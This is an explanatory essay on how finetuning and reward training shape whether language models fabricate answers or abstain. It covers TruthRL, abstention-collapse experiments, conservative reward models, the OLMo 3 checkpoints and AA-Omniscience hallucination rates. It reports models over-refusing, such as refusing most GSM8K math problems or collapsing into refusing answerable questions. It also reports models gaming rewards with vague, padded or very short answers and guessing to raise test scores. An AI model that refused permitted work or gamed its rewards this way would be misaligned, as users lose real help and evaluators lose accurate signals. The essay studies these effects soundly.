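Training a model to abstain on some questions can make it abstain on subjects where that makes no sense. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, replacing the answer with "I don't know" if none of 256 sampled responses was right, an even stricter test than SliCK. The model then refused 91.3% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before finetuning. Relabeling wasn't the only cause of the drop, since a model finetuned on the true CRAG answers solved only 16.3%. But that model failed by giving wrong answers. The relabeled model's refusals are more like those caused by Recall Rewrite, which led a model to refuse requests for creative writing.

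High refusal rates on unanswerable questions can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' relabeled LLaMA-7B refused 99.5% of questions about invented things, such as an animal called the Leogoteo, but it also refused more than half of the ordinary ParaRel questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded both for declining unanswerable questions and for explaining what is missing, with no loss of performance on answerable ones. But because unanswerable questions have the same correct response for every model, training on them can't teach a model which answerable questions lie outside its own knowledge.

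### Why rewards impose no unknown target

Goldberg argued for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own answers more probable if they earn high rewards. The mathematics shows how differently it treats an unknown fact. If the model gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a)$ and the answer earns reward $r(a)$, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the score of $a$ is

$$p(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big),$$

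where $\bar r$ is the average reward over the model's answers.

Suppose a model is asked where Benedict is and gives the correct answer, Hubbard County, a probability of 0.001, "I don't know" 0.05, and various wrong places the remaining 0.949. A right answer gets a reward of 2, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, so the mean reward $\bar r$ is about −2.85. Training pushes Hubbard County up with a force of only 0.005, compared with 0.999 under log loss, because the model hardly ever produces that answer. It pushes the abstention up with a force of 0.14, about 30 times as hard.

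The factor $p(a)$ also means that a model must sometimes abstain before rewards can teach it to abstain more. Most trials start from models already finetuned for conversation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some supervised training on abstentions before the reward-based training can help, if developers apply it carefully.

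### The confidence at which answering pays

The rewards determine when a model should guess. Let a right answer earn $c$, a wrong one $-w$ and an abstention $a$, and let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering is better on average when

$$cp - w(1-p) > a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{a+w}{c+w}.$$

Kang and colleagues tested two sets of rewards on Llama 2 7B. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When an abstention earned 0, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above a confidence threshold of 60%. When an abstention also earned −3, the threshold was zero, so any guess with some chance of being right was better than abstaining.

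On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, a blind guess is right 25% of the time and earns $5 \times 0.25 - 3 = -1.75$ on average. This is better than the −3 that one model received for abstaining, but worse than the 0 that the other received. So as the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards random guesses and the second towards abstention. The same happened with written answers on TriviaQA. On both datasets, the models still favored the right answer on familiar questions.

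Rewards also change the best blind guess. In the birthplace example, log loss favored guessing each country as often as it occurs. The reward instead favors answering "the United States" every time if abstaining is penalized. Without that penalty, it favors abstaining, because answering "the United States" is right only 30% of the time and earns −1.5 on average.

### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. The algorithm samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. Training discourages abstention on a question when right answers outnumber wrong ones, because the average is then above 0, and encourages it when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Which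 questions count as unknown therefore changes as the model changes. When Wei and colleagues added an extra reward for abstaining on questions that a test before training had marked as unknown, overall results got slightly worse.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's answers without retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
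| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL and R-Tuning abstained about equally often, but TruthRL's rate of correct answers was 11 percentage points higher and its rate of wrong answers 13 points lower. It had learned better than R-Tuning which questions to refuse. It also abstained on only 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%.

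SFT on true answers removed all abstentions and raised the share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 75.2%, as Schulman and Goldberg feared. The model also stopped reasoning before it answered, which may explain some of the lost right answers. But the model rewarded only for right answers stopped abstaining too, though it was never shown any targets. So even without unknown targets, a model can stop saying "I don't know" simply because abstaining never earns more than a wrong guess.

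Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining on CRAG, with retrieved documents. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the confidence thresholds for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. As the reward rose, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then 50.5%. The first increase barely reduced right answers, while the second reduced them more than it reduced wrong ones. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value, though they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the reward with 0 for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* also favors moderate rewards for abstention, particularly for larger models.

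### Rewarding every answer that isn't false

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) went further and gave an abstention the same reward as a right answer. A checking model compares each response with web pages on the subject. The reward is 1 if nothing in the response contradicts the pages and 0 otherwise. By the formula above, the threshold is 100%, so answering never has a higher expected reward than refusing, and a model could get the full reward by refusing every question.

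A second term prevents this by penalizing the model for moving away from its original probabilities $p_0$, with a weight $\beta$. The best response distribution for a single question is then

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for the larger model, wrong responses practically vanish, and the ratio of right answers to abstentions stays the same. A model that was right 60% of the time, wrong 35% and abstained 5% would end up right 92% of the time and abstain 8%. For Benedict, a model that put 0.1% probability on the right county and 5% on "I don't know" would end up abstaining 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this, since the model has to generalize to new questions.

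The average share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's open-ended answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on the obscure questions of PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on the science questions of GPQA. Chen and colleagues describe these last two drops as reductions of 44.4% and 21.7%, but those figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

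Training reduced the share of right answers on PopQA only slightly, from about 20% to 18%, while abstentions rose to 55.2%. When the instructions required an answer to every question, the trained model got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% for the original. It had therefore stopped fabricating many answers without forgetting facts, which few of the SFT trials could show. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

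SFT on the most accurate of eight responses by the same model reduced false claims in open-ended answers by only one point. A reward for the share of supported claims reduced them nearly as much as the all-or-nothing reward, but it made the model's chat responses worse. The model learned to add true but irrelevant claims and to make vague statements that are hard to get wrong. Setting $\beta$ too low had a similar effect with the all-or-nothing reward, as the model resorted to very short answers.

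### When rewards teach a model to refuse everything

A penalty for errors can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, considered rewards of 1 for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ideal learner would answer exactly the questions on which its chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. But a real model uses the same parameters for every question, so if answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions pushes it towards refusing the easy ones too.

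Che and colleagues proved that the penalty for moving away from the original model can become too weak to pull the model back once it has almost stopped answering. If the model answers with probability $s$, the slopes of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor $s(1-s)$. When $s$ is near zero, both slopes are too, so training barely changes the model.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 held-out questions that it could nearly always answer. Within ten updates, the median probability that the model would try to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The drop didn't happen when they removed the reward signal from the questions the model usually got wrong. So training on questions a model can't answer can stop it from trying to answer questions it can, even when training supplies no unknown targets.

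In the experiment, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed but recovered on many questions after more than 6,000 updates. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because a model that answers every question may not lose points on TruthRL's training data. This explanation fits TruthRL's results with retrieved documents better than its results without them, because without documents, models that always answered were wrong more often than right on CRAG.

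*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a direct safeguard for models that search for information. The reward for refusing is higher on questions that the model is less likely to get right, and it falls if the model starts to refuse too often. Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report a confidence $c$ in each answer. Software later withholds the answers with low confidence. The reward for the reported confidence is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right.

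Correct answers need a separate reward, because otherwise a model could earn more by being reliably wrong. A model that honestly reports a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average, but one that honestly reports a 10% chance earns 0.91. Che and colleagues show that the reward for a right answer must exceed 1 to remove this incentive at every probability of being right. With a reward of 2, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of answers it would release rose from 47% to about 80%.

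### Reward models guess too

All these rewards require a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For long answers, checking every claim against outside sources is slow, so developers often train a second language model, the reward model, to predict the score. A reward model also has limited knowledge, so it may be unable to predict some of its training labels, just as a question-answering model is unable to predict Hubbard County.

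Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers among the familiar examples. When the unfamiliar examples were all correct, the reward model learned to approve unfamiliar answers in general, and when they were all incorrect, it learned to reject them. In both cases it guessed blindly, as the finetuned models did with the letters B and C.

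A reward model does more harm by scoring claims too high than too low. Suppose each true claim in a biography earns 2 and each false one −3, and the reward model is trained on a stronger model's writing, in which unfamiliar claims are true 80% of the time. It will then score any unfamiliar claim at $5 \times 0.8 - 3 = 1$. If only 20% of such claims are true when they come from the weaker model being trained, their real average value is −2, but training still rewards that model for inventing more of them.

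Kang and colleagues call their remedy a conservative reward model. They sample its training examples from the same base model it starts from and score them against outside sources. Claims unfamiliar to the reward model were also unfamiliar to the model that wrote them, so they are mostly false, and the reward model learns to guess a low score for them. Developers need outside checks only for this dataset, which contains far fewer answers than reinforcement learning has to score.

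The trials used Llama 2 7B, and the standard reward model was trained on responses from GPT-3.5. The table shows the average share of true facts.

| Training | Biographies (%) | Film and book plots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47 | 45 |
| Rewards from the standard model | 53 | 54 |
| Rewards from the conservative model | 64 | 80 |

The model trained with conservative rewards produced far fewer false facts and about as many true ones. When asked for the premise of the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a small yellow dog owned by a boy named Jimmy. The conservative model said that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

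Chen and colleagues' checker depends less on the knowledge stored in a reward model, because it uses web pages, but it has a similar gap. It penalizes only contradictions, so a false claim that no page mentions earns the full reward. Such claims are most likely on obscure subjects, where models fabricate most. Chen and colleagues also dropped training prompts with fewer than three relevant pages, which probably removed many of the subjects where training in abstention was most needed.

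## Evidence from released models

Most of the trials described so far finetuned small models on a few thousand examples. Released models show the outcome of training at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Developers may change the pretraining text, the finetuning examples and the rewards at once between releases, and most keep their training data private.

### InstructGPT

The oldest such result appears to contradict the conjecture. In 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, first by SFT on human demonstrations and then with rewards based on human preferences. A reader of Goldberg's essay, posting as eminorhan, pointed to a chart in OpenAI's paper in which the SFT model hallucinated less than both the base model and the reward-trained model. Schulman, whose argument the essay retells, co-authored the paper.

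Another reader, tomatopuree, replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that the SFT model beat the reward-trained one only at the largest size (175 billion parameters) and by a small margin. This objection does not affect the comparison with the base model, which matters more here.

The kind of task explains most of the conflict. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports hallucination on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a text or answering questions about it. An output counted as a hallucination if it added information that wasn't in the text. InstructGPT's rate was 21% and GPT-3's was 41%, but this compares the finished model with the base model and doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

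In such tasks the prompt supplies the facts. A model that has never heard of Benedict can still summarize an article about it, so a faithful summary is a predictable target and the theory of label noise gives no reason to expect harm. Ren and colleagues saw something similar when they added evidence to their training prompts. GPT-3 also needed careful prompting to attempt many of these tasks, so it may have added some information because it wasn't following the instruction. Goldberg's argument covers only questions that a model must answer from memory, so the InstructGPT result doesn't test it.

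### Llama 3

By 2024 at least one large developer, Meta, had made the conjecture part of its policy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training (all training after pretraining) should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

To apply the principle, Meta's developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They then sampled several answers to each question from the model. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which the developers added to the training data.

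This is a form of relabeling with abstentions, and it does not relabel the half-known facts that Gekhman and colleagues found most useful for training. But because every question came from a passage in the pretraining data, some refusals may be for facts that the model had stored but failed to recall.

### The OLMo 3 checkpoints

OLMo 3 7B's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so the stages can be compared. The stages were SFT, then preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with rewards that software can verify. Becker and colleagues tested all three copies on the 500 biographies and 500 WildHalu subjects they used for their own models. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

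| Last stage completed | Biographies refused | Supported biography claims | Unsupported biography claims | Biography claims supported (%) | WildHalu claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7 | 76.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8 | 78.5 |

The later stages more than halved the unsupported claims about people without reducing the supported ones. Most of this improvement and nearly all of the new refusals came with DPO.

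Refusals could account for most of the rise in the percentage. Averaged by person, Wikipedia supported about 33% of the SFT model's claims about the 491 people it described, and about 49% of the final model's claims about 271 people. Dropping 220 people from the SFT model's biographies would raise its average by that much if only about 14% of its claims about them were supported, which is plausible for obscure people. Refusals were not the only change, because the final model made slightly more supported claims while describing far fewer people. But on WildHalu, where it refused only 29 subjects, its accuracy hardly changed.

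Goldberg expected roughly this sequence. After SFT the model described almost everyone, and it learned to decline once training involved comparing or scoring responses. However, the comparison doesn't include the base model, which may have fabricated just as much, so it can't show that SFT made fabrication worse.

Becker and colleagues also finetuned the OLMo base model themselves. Wikipedia supported 37.3% of the model's claims about people after SFT on human answers and 47.3% after Recall Rewrite, with 120 refusals. This 10-point gain from changing the SFT targets was about half the gain the official model got from the later stages.

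Alibaba's chat version of Qwen 3 4B shows the same mixture of caution and accuracy. It refused to write 243 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 60.5% of its claims in the others. It also made 6,100 supported claims, more than any of the versions that Becker and colleagues trained from the same base model. One of those versions was trained on Tülu 3, a much larger instruction dataset, but it refused only one biography, and Wikipedia supported 34.4% of its claims. More SFT data alone evidently doesn't make a model cautious. Alibaba hasn't released its data mixture or intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell which part of training made its model cautious.

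### How often current models guess

For the largest models, the best available figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of factual knowledge. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and only an expert should be able to answer them. Models can't search the web, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

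A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the shares of responses in these four groups, the hallucination rate is

$$h = \frac{i}{p+i+a} = \frac{i}{1-c}.$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The test also has a net score, $100\,(c-i)$, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one.

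In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

The next table converts the October figures to shares of all questions, because a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The shares for Opus 5.5 follow from its rate and its net score of 48.

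| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or no answer (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |

GPT-6.2 Astra got more questions right than Opus 5.5, so it got at most about a fifth of them wrong. Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher net score than Argon, although its hallucination rate is 12 times as high. Argon is the better choice if a wrong answer harms a user more than about 1.1 times as much as a right answer helps.

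A low rate isn't a sign of knowledge either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On a September leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

### Why the spread doesn't point to the finetuning data

These figures don show whether Gemini 4 Argon guesses so rarely because Google removed unknown targets from its SFT data or for some other reason. The OLMo checkpoints show that a model's refusals can increase more than twentyfold after SFT ends, and the trials of reward-based training show that the reward for abstaining can make a model abstain more or less often.

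The measure also combines fabrication with factual forgetting, since it counts any question a model fails as one whose answer it doesn't know. Separating them would require asking the base model the same questions, but companies seldom release the base versions of their leading models.

Rates change a lot between one company's releases. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, while accuracy rose only modestly. On the revised test, Astra's rate was 50%, and that of its next version, GPT-6.2, was 59%. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% between Argon and Carbon, while accuracy rose by 10 points. OpenAI and Google may have changed their SFT data, their rewards, or both between these releases.

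If the theory is right, a larger model finetuned on the same SFT data should learn to guess less, because fewer of the targets are unknown to it. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with public weights, accuracy rises with size but hallucination rates don't consistently fall. This is a weak test of the theory, because the developers used different SFT data and the questions that a larger model fails are harder.

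Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few models whose developer has made its policy on unknown facts public. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for the model, one of the lowest at the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. This result is consistent with Meta's policy working. But Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, and no one has published results for a Llama model trained without the knowledge-probing data.

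### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues give a reason why fabrication survives the training after pretraining, and it doesn't involve unknown targets. This reason is separate from their lower bound on errors, which concerns pretraining. Most tests score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains.

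Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60% of the questions on a test. One abstains on the rest and scores 60%. The other guesses on the rest, gets a quarter of them right, and scores 70%, but 30% of its answers are false. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model's score would drop to 40%.

This preference can enter a model in two ways. Developers may use the same scoring as a reward in training, and Wei and colleagues showed that rewarding only right answers eliminates abstentions. Developers may also train several versions and release the one with the best test results. Either way, a model could learn to guess even if its SFT data contained only facts it knew.

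Both explanations can be true. Kang and colleagues changed how a model treated unfamiliar questions by altering only the SFT targets, with no test scores involved, so scoring can't be the whole cause. For OLMo 3, the stages after SFT made the model decline questions about more people, which is hard to reconcile with a version of the scoring argument in which all later training favors guessing. If a released model's training is private, outsiders can't distinguish the two causes.

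Kalai and colleagues think that adding more tests of hallucination won't help much while the best-known tests still penalize abstention. They want the existing tests to change their scoring. The Intelligence Index, a combined score that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models, now does this to a small extent. In the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the test contributes

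$$0.10\,c + 0.05\,(1-h).$$

Suppose a model starts to answer a few questions on which it used to abstain, each with probability $q$ of being right. Differentiating the expression shows that its index score rises only if

$$q > \frac{1}{2(1-c) + (1-h)}.$$

The threshold is about 58% for a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results and about 84% for one with Claude Opus 5.5's. It would be zero if only accuracy counted. Even a small weight on the hallucination rate therefore makes most guesses lower the expected score on this test.

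The incentive is modest compared with what a developer can gain elsewhere. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy, its index score would rise by 2.4 points. It already scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, even though its hallucination rate went up. The index also still includes tests scored the older way. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with a weight of 10%, counts only right answers, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, so wrong guesses lose no points.
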